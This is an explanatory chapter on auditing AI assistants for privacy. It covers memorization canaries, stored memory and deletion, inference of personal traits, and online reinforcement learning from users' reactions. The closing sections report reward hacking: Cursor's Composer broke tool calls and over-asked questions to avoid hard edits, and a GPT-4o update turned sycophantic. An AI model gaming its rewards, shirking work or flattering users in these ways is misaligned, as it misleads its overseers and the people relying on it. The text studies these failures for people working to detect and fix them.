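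The result also stops being reliable when training resumes. Borkar and colleagues saved their model after each tenth of the training run and found addresses that they couldn't extract at one checkpoint but could extract later, even though each address had appeared only once in the training data. Up to a third of the memorization in their experiments was of this kind. Later text with similar names usually triggered it. When the researchers removed such text and repeated the training, the model produced only 10 of the 177 addresses. Training on a conversation about another Paul could therefore make the model output a detail about the first one, so the company has to test old canaries again after each update.

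### Formal privacy auditing

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model. Its main parameter, ε, limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker's rate of correct "yes" answers can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. A formal audit uses canaries to test whether the software stays within that limit. The audit can prove that the real ε is at least some value, which exposes a faulty program if that value is higher than the claimed ε. It can't prove an upper limit on ε, which requires a mathematical proof and a correct implementation of the algorithm.

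Older audits trained a model many times, with and without a canary. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) needs only one run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores every canary, for example by its loss. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and skips those in between. In the simplest case, if the program satisfies ε, each guess has a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of being right. That is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. Too many correct guesses for the claimed ε show that the program does not satisfy it.

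An audit of this kind can miss even a total failure. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a check on an algorithm meant to guarantee ε = 4, after someone had deliberately removed all its protective noise. With 200 canaries, the auditor made 100 guesses and got every one right. But a sound program with ε = 4 could produce that result about 16% of the time (0.982 to the power of 100), so it didn't count as evidence of a fault. The test would have needed perhaps 2,000 canaries. Auditors can also report a fault that doesn't exist if they try many cut-off scores and report the best one. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that choosing the score this way makes the usual confidence interval invalid.

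Exposure can be converted roughly into a lower bound on ε. Jagielski derives that ε is at least ln 2 × (median exposure − 1), before correcting for sampling error. A median of 6.64 bits gives about 3.9. If each canary appeared 16 times, the auditor must divide that bound by 16, which leaves 0.24 for a single appearance. Repeated canaries help show when a model starts to memorize, but they provide little information about the guarantee for someone who appears once. A company that wants to know both should plant a small group of repeated canaries and, preferably in a separate run, a few thousand that appear only once.

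## Auditing what an assistant has stored

Stored memory needs its own audit, because a remark like Paul's is more likely to leak from a saved note than from the weights.

### How stored memory works

Products differ, but most memory software for AI agents follows a loop like the one that *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes. Suppose Marta has just told her assistant about Paul's dialysis:

1. The software shows a language model the new messages, a few recent ones and any related memories, and the model selects what to keep.
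2. The model writes a short fact ("Paul has dialysis on Tuesdays"), updates an older fact or summarizes the session.
3. The software adds the entry to a search index.
4. When Marta later plans a birthday party, the software retrieves the entries closest in meaning to her request and puts them in the model's context window.
5. If Marta deletes the entry, the software removes it from the store and should also remove it from the index.

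The model sees old memories when it writes new ones, so a detail can spread from entry to entry. In one test run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Deleted memories can also remain in unexpected places, such as unused parts of the database file. One version of mem0, a popular memory package, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

### Entries that nobody requested

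Users can ask an assistant to remember something, but the system makes most entries on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, mainly in the United States and Europe, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, and for 96% of them the researchers found no request to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some unusually worded requests.

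About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, most often health. About 35% of participants had health information in ChatGPT's memory, although OpenAI said in its guidance that it had trained ChatGPT not to save such details unless asked. These figures are approximate because a model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

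The study doesn't count entries about other people separately. Names were the most common kind of personal data, but the figures don't distinguish users' names from those of their friends and relatives. The data also predates the version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI released in June 2026.

A later audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), also found that ChatGPT saved health facts without being asked. The riskiest entries often combined a diagnosis with the person's age and location, which could identify someone even without a name.

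### What five assistants stored and what users could see

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran the broadest test of commercial products so far. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from blood type to bankruptcy, and chose unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

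The invented users revealed their details during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left memory on, and looked for the attributes in three ways. They read the memory page, asked a general question about what the assistant remembered, and asked about each attribute individually. The table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method found.

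| Assistant | Memory page | General question | One question per attribute | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 |

The study describes its main finding on visibility in two ways, one suggesting that users see only about 20% of what is stored and the other that they see 20% less than is stored. In the detailed results, the memory pages revealed an average of 20.7% of the attributes and individual questions revealed 41.9%, a difference of 21.2 percentage points. The pages therefore showed about half as much as the questions did.

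The rest is hidden memory, which the assistant can use but the user can't find by reading the page. An outsider can't tell whether it comes from a separate store or from chats that the company hasn't fully deleted. Gemini's result may be out of date, since Google added a memory page in November.

An assistant that stores few attributes overall can still store sensitive ones. Claude stored the fewest attributes but retained all the financial ones. ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes.

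In another set of accounts, users pasted in documents and emails whose wording an assistant might mistake for a request to save the contents. Average storage rose from 48.9% to 57.6%, and Copilot's rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Pasted text often concerns other people, so a builder should let only the user's own instructions trigger a save.

### What remains after deletion

Jarin and colleagues next deleted all chats and memories through each product's own controls and waited 48 hours. All five assistants still revealed some details. In the accounts with ordinary conversations, ChatGPT answered 26.7% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 35.0% when the researchers deleted only the chats. Claude's figure fell from 10.1% to 0.6%, and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero, though Gemini still revealed a few details in response to other kinds of prompt.

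Copilot's results show how unstable such figures can be. After deletion, its score barely changed in accounts with ordinary conversations (24.8% to 23.8%) but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in accounts with pasted text. The study used only two invented people, too few to show which result is typical. Some correct answers may also have been guesses, since a relationship status is much easier to guess than a rare illness.

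Auditors can rule out guessing by also testing a comparison account that never received the secret. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent an invented code, copied it into a summary, and deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. A single question recovered the code from the first agent in 68% of cases and never from the second.

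When the researchers also removed every summary based on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. Their software recorded every message each summary used, but a real product may not. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes keeping such a record and counting a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the message is gone too.

Even that may not be enough if other messages hint at the same fact. Marta's assistant could delete every mention of dialysis and still have records of Paul's clinic appointments and diet. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations, where about eight messages hinted at each secret without stating it.

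The researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them. The assistants then answered 17% to 77% of questions about the secrets correctly, depending on the memory design and the model. The same models answered 85% to 99% correctly when given the remaining relevant records directly. An assistant that can't answer may therefore still hold the information, and a differently worded question could bring it up.

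When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. This was mainly because the software searched for messages resembling the deletion request, and many of the clues used different words. Searching more widely helped. The researchers wrote the clues to reveal each secret when combined, so the study doesn't show how often secrets can be recovered this way from real conversations.

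Despite these problems, stored memory is easier to erase than weights, because the company can search it for Paul's name and delete what it finds without retraining. Memory is also useful, since Marta doesn't have to repeat a guest's allergy before every dinner. And it is mostly accurate. In the study by Dash and colleagues, a model judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased what the user had said and only 4% had no support. But these advantages depend on access to the whole store, which outside auditors and users usually don't have.

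### Sending and saving other people's details

An assistant that can send messages may pass on what it remembers. Jarin and colleagues tested this only with Gemini, because the other four assistants didn't send emails on their own. Gemini revealed the attribute being tested to the recipient in 31.9% of attempts, though nobody had mentioned it in that session. It leaked 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) at least once.

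The researchers used prompts that could provoke a leak, so the rate for everyday emails may well be lower. The attributes described the account holders, but some also involved their families. The leaked details included relatives' names, a mother's maiden name and a family estrangement.

To protect Paul, an assistant has to recognize that a message contains information about him. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight open models, using 97 invented situations such as sharing a group photo or a contact list. Six of the eight scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to several people. The models did worse at naming the other people involved. Seven scored below about 74%, and the best reached about 80%.

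The models' judgments about whether to share the data varied more. The two largest Qwen models gave the expected answer 91% to 96% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so about 75% of the time. But the expected answer was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The question about shared ownership has the same weakness, because its expected answer was always "yes". The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also didn't have the models take any actions, and Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers about privacy didn't reliably predict what they did as agents.

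A builder can avoid some of these problems by keeping sensitive details out of memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 American users about times they had wanted an assistant to forget something. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories, including private information about family and close relations, romantic relationships, and tensions with friends or colleagues. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the survey doesn't show how common the wish is.

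Existing controls mostly require users to turn memory off, choose a temporary chat before they start, or find and delete entries afterwards. Xu and colleagues built an alternative, FENCE, in which users choose categories once and the software keeps matching conversations out of memory. All 15 categories are on by default. The 15 participants in a trial found FENCE more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards.

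This would help Paul because there would be no saved entry to delete later. But Marta could turn off the relevant categories, and excluding the whole conversation would also lose "not Tuesdays". A builder can avoid both problems with a mandatory learning specification that bars the assistant from learning guests' health details but lets it learn practical limits like that one.

### An audit for bystanders

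Because these studies say little about bystanders, a builder should test for them directly. The following procedure combines the most useful parts of the experiments:

1. Invent about twenty relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Give each one a secret drawn at random from a list, such as an illness or a plan to change jobs, and a practical limit, such as a nut allergy.
2. Open two new accounts and hold the same conversations in both, but include the secrets in only one. The other account shows how often the assistant guesses correctly.
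3. Introduce the people in the ways the product would normally encounter them, such as chat messages, pasted emails, calendar invitations and guests' voices. For a few people, include only scattered clues.
4. Wait for any background jobs to run, then read the memory page. If possible, also search the database, index, summaries and history tables.
5. In new sessions, ask about the people in the user's life, then about each person, and then about each detail. Also set tasks that might draw on a secret without mentioning it, such as planning a dinner.
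6. Ask the assistant to email a caterer, share a calendar and book a table, using addresses that the tester controls. Read everything it sends.
7. Delete the original messages, then the memory entries, and finally all remaining chats and memories. After each stage, wait at least 48 hours and repeat steps 4 to 6.

Suppose the assistant gives the right illness for nine of the twenty people in the account with the secrets and for one in the other account. Probably about one of the nine answers was a guess and the rest came from memory. The tester should ask in several ways because one denial proves little. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, Copilot denied knowing a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it when prompted differently.

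The tester should also search the full text of each reply. In one experiment by Saleh and colleagues, about three quarters of the replies from two models contained the secret, but the automatic scoring program recorded no leaks because it looked for the answer in the wrong field. A builder with access to the store can also give the model all the surviving records about a person, as Zhang and colleagues did, to find secrets that the assistant's own search misses.

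For outgoing messages, the tester should check both what the assistant reveals and what it leaves out. The caterer needs to know about a guest's nut allergy but not about the guest's depression. An assistant that never mentions anyone's needs would pass a test for leaks, but the caterer could then serve a guest something dangerous.

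## Testing for skills and inferences nobody trained for

An assistant can pass a memory audit and still tell a stranger that a man named Paul is probably on dialysis. It may have inferred this from seeing that he is never free on Tuesdays, avoids bananas and parks near a clinic. Deleting every stored record of his illness stops the assistant from recalling it, but the MemCut tests showed that deletion doesn't prevent this kind of inference. The assistant needs only the clues and a general skill at combining them, which works equally well on people it has never encountered.

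A tester can distinguish inference from recall by opening a new account and giving the assistant the same clues about Henrik, an invented guest who appears in no training data. If the assistant suggests kidney disease as readily for Henrik as for Paul, it is inferring, but if it succeeds only with Paul, it is probably recalling. Canary audits can't detect inference because the secrets they use are random and can't be worked out from clues.

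### Overlearning

A neural network's inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the network uses to produce its answer. A representation learned for one task often contains information that is useful for others. Overlearning is when a model learns to represent attributes that were neither specified in its training task nor necessary for it.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed this with seven tasks. They trained a model for each task, then trained a small second network to predict something else from the first model's last layer. The final column shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

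| What the model learned to predict | What its last layer revealed | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Score, from a review | Which of 137 authors | 33.1% | 15.9% |
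| Mortality risk, from medical records | Patient's age range | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Identity, from a head in a photo | Whether two heads were in the same photo | 88.0% | 68.5% |

A gender classifier trained only on white faces revealed the race of new faces almost as well (62.0%). Training the face model to hide race reduced the figure to 53.3%, but another network partly reversed this, raising it to 59.4%.

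However, guessing is a weak baseline. A photograph of a face usually contains clues about race, so a network that merely passes on enough of the picture will beat guessing even if training taught it nothing about race. As with memorized names, a tester has to compare the model with its earlier version before attributing the result to training.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, while predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55. But the researchers had trained these models to predict race, so the result shows that X-rays contain information about race, not that a model learns to detect it while being trained on disease.

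Later studies tested models trained only to detect disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* froze all but the final layer of such models, retrained that layer to predict demographics, and found information about age, race and sex in models for X-rays, eye images and skin images. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) measured AUCs of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race in a chest X-ray model.

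Much of what medical imaging models encode about race may not come from medical training. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), race could be predicted from a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.78 and from DINOv2, a general image model, with an AUC of 0.76. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites similar results, in which single-disease models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs. Race predictions are not always reliable, however. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* traced race predictions from heart ultrasound to other differences between the patient groups, and the predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals.

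### Inferring personal details from text, photographs and voices

Language models can infer personal details without any further training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and location. In one invented example, the writer mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

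The researchers found that the models had memorized only a few common quotes and web addresses from the comments, so their answers were inferences. But the labels came from people who read the same profiles, and some may be wrong. The score shows that the model could match careful human readers, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Newer tests show that how well models infer personal traits depends heavily on the strength of the clues. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had open models with 8 to 36 billion weights infer ethnic and cultural background from de-identified résumés, and overall they identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was perfect with the most obvious clues, but the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest ones. Even then, the models named a group when they could have declined. A test that uses only obvious clues would therefore make all these models look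 equally capable.

A model may also answer confidently without any basis. *DAIQ* (2025) asks models to describe the author of a question that contains no demographic information, and counts any answer other than abstaining as overreach. Wrong guesses can also harm bystanders. If an assistant notes that Paul has a drinking problem because he refuses wine, the note is false but still damaging.

For images, *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 36 private attributes and concluded that the main risk comes from reasoning, which lets a model link details across pictures. Twenty photographs of Paul's kitchen might together show his diet, his medicines and his usual day at the clinic, even though any one of them may reveal little.

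Results for voices are more uneven. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on 22,064 real clips. The nine models the researchers class as open source identified gender 92.9% of the time on average, but accent only 25.9% and education 14.5%. One model scored 61.2% on income but 8.0% on social class, so it probably lacks a general ability to judge status from a voice. Newer models may do better.

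Two of the benchmark's controls are worth copying. The researchers gave models a transcript without the sound, and even the best scores fell below chance, which confirmed that the information was in the voice. They also asked the same questions about empty audio to find each model's default guesses. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o-Audio scored zero on weight because it refused every question, so the score reflects its tendency to refuse, not its ability to infer weight.

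### Running a probe test

A model may represent an attribute without mentioning it in any reply, so a tester should look inside the model as well as at its answers. A probe, the simple classifier used in the photograph experiments by Ju and colleagues, does this by predicting an attribute from the model's activations. The test has six steps:

1. List the attributes and skills to look for, starting with the "must not learn" lines of the learning specification. For Marta's speaker, these might include guests' illnesses and the ability to recognize guests by voice.
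2. Collect conversations from paid volunteers or write them for invented people, with known labels and equal numbers in each group. Remove direct mentions of the attribute.
3. Run the conversations through the model as it was before adaptation and as it is now, and save the activations from several layers.
4. Train the same kind of probe on each set of activations, and test it on people who were not in the probe's training data.
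5. Repeat the comparison with a control task.
6. Test whether the skill appears in behaviour, first in ordinary tasks and then with prompts designed to bring it out.

Splitting the data by person, as *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) does, keeps the probe from scoring well by recognizing individuals. The choice of activations also matters. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), Liu, Qu and colleagues tried to read patients' recorded race from a language model that processes hospital notes. The five groups were equal in size, so chance was 20%. A linear probe scored about 32% on activations averaged over the whole prompt. A small neural network scored only 23.6% on the activations at the prompt's last token, so a tester who checked only that token would have missed most of the information.

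The control task shows how much the probe can learn on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. For household conversations, a tester can randomly label every clinic, shop and street "A" or "B" and train a probe to predict the label of the place mentioned. If it scores high, the probe for illness may only have memorized which clinics go with which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. This measure is rough because, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects, memorizing random labels doesn't resemble ordinary language.

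Suppose the probe predicts whether a guest has a chronic illness, and chance is 50%. It is right 70% of the time on the original model and 85% of the time after the company fine-tunes the model on household conversations. Only the 15-point gain can be attributed to deployment data. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model might report 35 points of unplanned learning, including 20 that were there before the company used any of its customers' data.

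The 15-point gain may still be an overestimate. Its margin of error is about 11 points either way with 100 test guests and about 4 with 1,000, treating the two scores as independent. If accuracy on the control task also rose, from 55% to 65%, selectivity went up by only 5 points, and the other 10 may have come from place names becoming easier to tell apart.

To find out which data caused the gain, the company can train a third model in the same way but leave out everything guests said. If the probe scores 81% on that model, guests' speech accounts for about 4 of the 15 points, and the other 11 come from Marta's own words or from fine-tuning in general.

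### Information that a model holds but may not use

The main objection to probes is that they show information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for medical models, and newer measurements support their objection. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one attribute at a time from the representations of six models, retrained the disease classifier and measured how much worse it became. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), and removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

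Whether the classifiers relied on an attribute depended more on how closely it was linked to the diagnosis in the hospital's data. The strength of that link explained about half of the variation. So a builder with little time should first test attributes that predict something the product is meant to get right. Paul's dialysis is one such attribute, because it predicts which evenings he will turn down.

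There are two good replies to the objection. First, the mere presence of the information can be a privacy risk. If the company stores activations in a search index, anyone who can read the index can train a probe to extract the information, whether or not the assistant ever uses it. Second, a tester can directly measure whether the assistant uses the information, though ordinary accuracy scores may not show this.

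Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In one dataset of 210 patients, removing age and sex from the models' representations lowered the AUC by up to 0.09. This drop could mean that the models treated old age as evidence of glaucoma, or that age and glaucoma change the eye in similar ways. When Sharma matched 79 diseased eyes with healthy ones from people of similar age, the removal no longer lowered the AUC, which suggests the models were using age as evidence. Fine-tuning one model on these photographs then nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes, but its overall accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

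Removing an attribute is a limited test because some information about it can remain. Kim and colleagues removed only the information a linear formula can find, and a small neural network could still predict sex from what was left with an AUC of 0.97. A small drop in performance after the removal therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the attribute.

With an assistant, the tester can instead prepare pairs of conversations that differ in one clue, such as whether a weekly appointment is at a dialysis clinic or a gym, and compare the replies. If the assistant recommends different restaurants or asks after the guest's health, it is using the clue. If the replies match but the probe succeeds, the builder should record the capability as not yet seen in behaviour and retest it after each update.

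### New skills and old ones brought out

Suppose the old assistant, when asked, names the right illness for 10% of invented guests, and the new one for 60%. Training may have taught the new assistant to make the inference, or only made it more likely to use a skill it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden skill and a missing one can look the same before fine-tuning.

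Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what the earlier model could produce with a realistic amount of effort. Training has elicited a skill if it makes common a right answer that the earlier model sometimes gave over many attempts, and has created one if the earlier model could not produce the answer with that effort. The same test applies to training on rewards, which can make a rare reply common.

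Repeated attempts are a fair test of whether a model can do something that is hard to do by luck, such as write a working program. They prove nothing for a yes-or-no question, because any model that varies its answers will eventually be right. For illnesses, the tester should compare average accuracy and try to get the old model's best performance by using several phrasings, worked examples, and perhaps brief fine-tuning on invented people. If the old model then reaches 55%, the deployment data mostly brought out an existing skill.

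Donoway and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference during training, called excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* · *L*final

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*final is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The result estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the data. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about guests, and its loss falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.2. If the whole drop comes after the first ten questions, the model has absorbed about 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits, too few to teach it much medicine. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, the total is about 400 bits, which looks more like teaching. An early drop can also mean the model has only learned the answer format, so the tester should explain the format in the prompt first.

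Eliciting a skill can take very little training. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. If so little training is enough, a company can't remove the risk by filtering its customers' conversations, because someone else could elicit the skill with a handful of examples.

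Fine-tuning can probably create skills as well. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked six image models and found gains over their starting scores, some on material the training did not directly cover. Training on category names alone temporarily raised one such score from about 13.9 to between 15.6 and 17.7. These gains are small, and a better method might have drawn the same performance from the original model.

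### How much deployed products have acquired

There is little evidence that deployed products acquire new inference skills from ambient data, and the closest laboratory comparisons give mixed results. Sharma's fine-tuned model relied more on age, but when Liu, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write hospital summaries, the same probe's accuracy on the last token went from 23.6% to 21.9%, a difference within the margin of error. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) found that, in speech models that learn across many devices, leaks were related to how well the base model already represented an attribute. For now, a builder should expect most worrying inferences to come from the base model. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they would need the activations of both the old and the new version.

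A product can also become better at inference without any change to its weights. In March, Marta's assistant may have one clue about Paul, and by December its memory may hold thirty. The tester should therefore vary the weights and the memory separately. In this invented example, the figures show how often the assistant correctly says whether a guest is ill, with chance at 50%:

| | Empty memory | Nine months of memory |
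|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 52% | 78% |
| Updated weights | 55% | 81% |

The updated weights add 3 points and the memory adds 26, so deleting old clues or keeping the assistant from combining them would help the guests far more than retraining the model.

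## Behaviour learned from users' reactions and past experience

Learning after release can also change what an assistant tends to do. When Marta thanks her assistant, repeats a request in an irritated voice or cancels a booking it made, the company can turn her reaction into a score and train on it. Training then makes whatever behaviour preceded high scores more likely, whether it helped Marta or only exploited a quirk in the scoring.

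### How a reaction becomes a reward

Tab, the autocomplete feature in the coding editor Cursor, is a simple case. It predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

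0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Changing the rewards to 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would raise the threshold to 50%, and users would see fewer suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to dismiss, which was the aim. The result also shows that a system's success rate can rise because it does less.

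Chat products get less feedback, because most users never rate a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for a larger model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more.

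The tone also became more bubbly, and helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. When the researchers set the weight too high, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since few people like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

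### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
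4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training data fresh, which matters because the method works best on data from the model being trained, and older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Training with real users also avoids the need to simulate programmers, who are much harder to imitate than their computers.

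In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from real use. The first two figures need a further check, because users would also keep a larger share of the agent's edits and complain less if it attempted only easy ones.

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. One involved tool calls, the structured requests through which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call avoids that expected loss because the example is discarded without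 a score.

A discarded example doesn't update the weights, so training never directly rewarded the broken calls. Presumably, each penalty made a genuine attempt at such a task less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, actions that were never penalized, including broken calls, became more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke the calls "deliberately", but this explanation doesn't require any intention. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

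The other habit was asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so when an edit looked risky, it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Without a fix, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilize the rate. One way to do this would be to add a small penalty for unnecessary questions, though too large a penalty would encourage careless edits.

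Simulated training produces odd habits too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and another that stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watches for these habits during training and adds rewards to correct them.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object to cheating, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

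This argument is convincing when users can see the failure and dislike it. A programmer whose code doesn't run will probably delete it or complain within the hour. Cursor's own example of clarifying questions is less clear-cut, because one polite question gives a programmer little reason to complain, and the problem was visible only in the overall editing rate. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and it doesn't cover behaviour that users enjoy but that harms them or other people.

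OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

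OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

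Wider use exposed the problem quickly, which partly supports Cursor's argument. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. So users' reactions can help reveal a bad update even when their ratings helped cause it, as long as the company looks at more than the ratings it trains on.

Some harmful conversations earn good ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over value judgments, or produce actions at odds with the user's own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate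 or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

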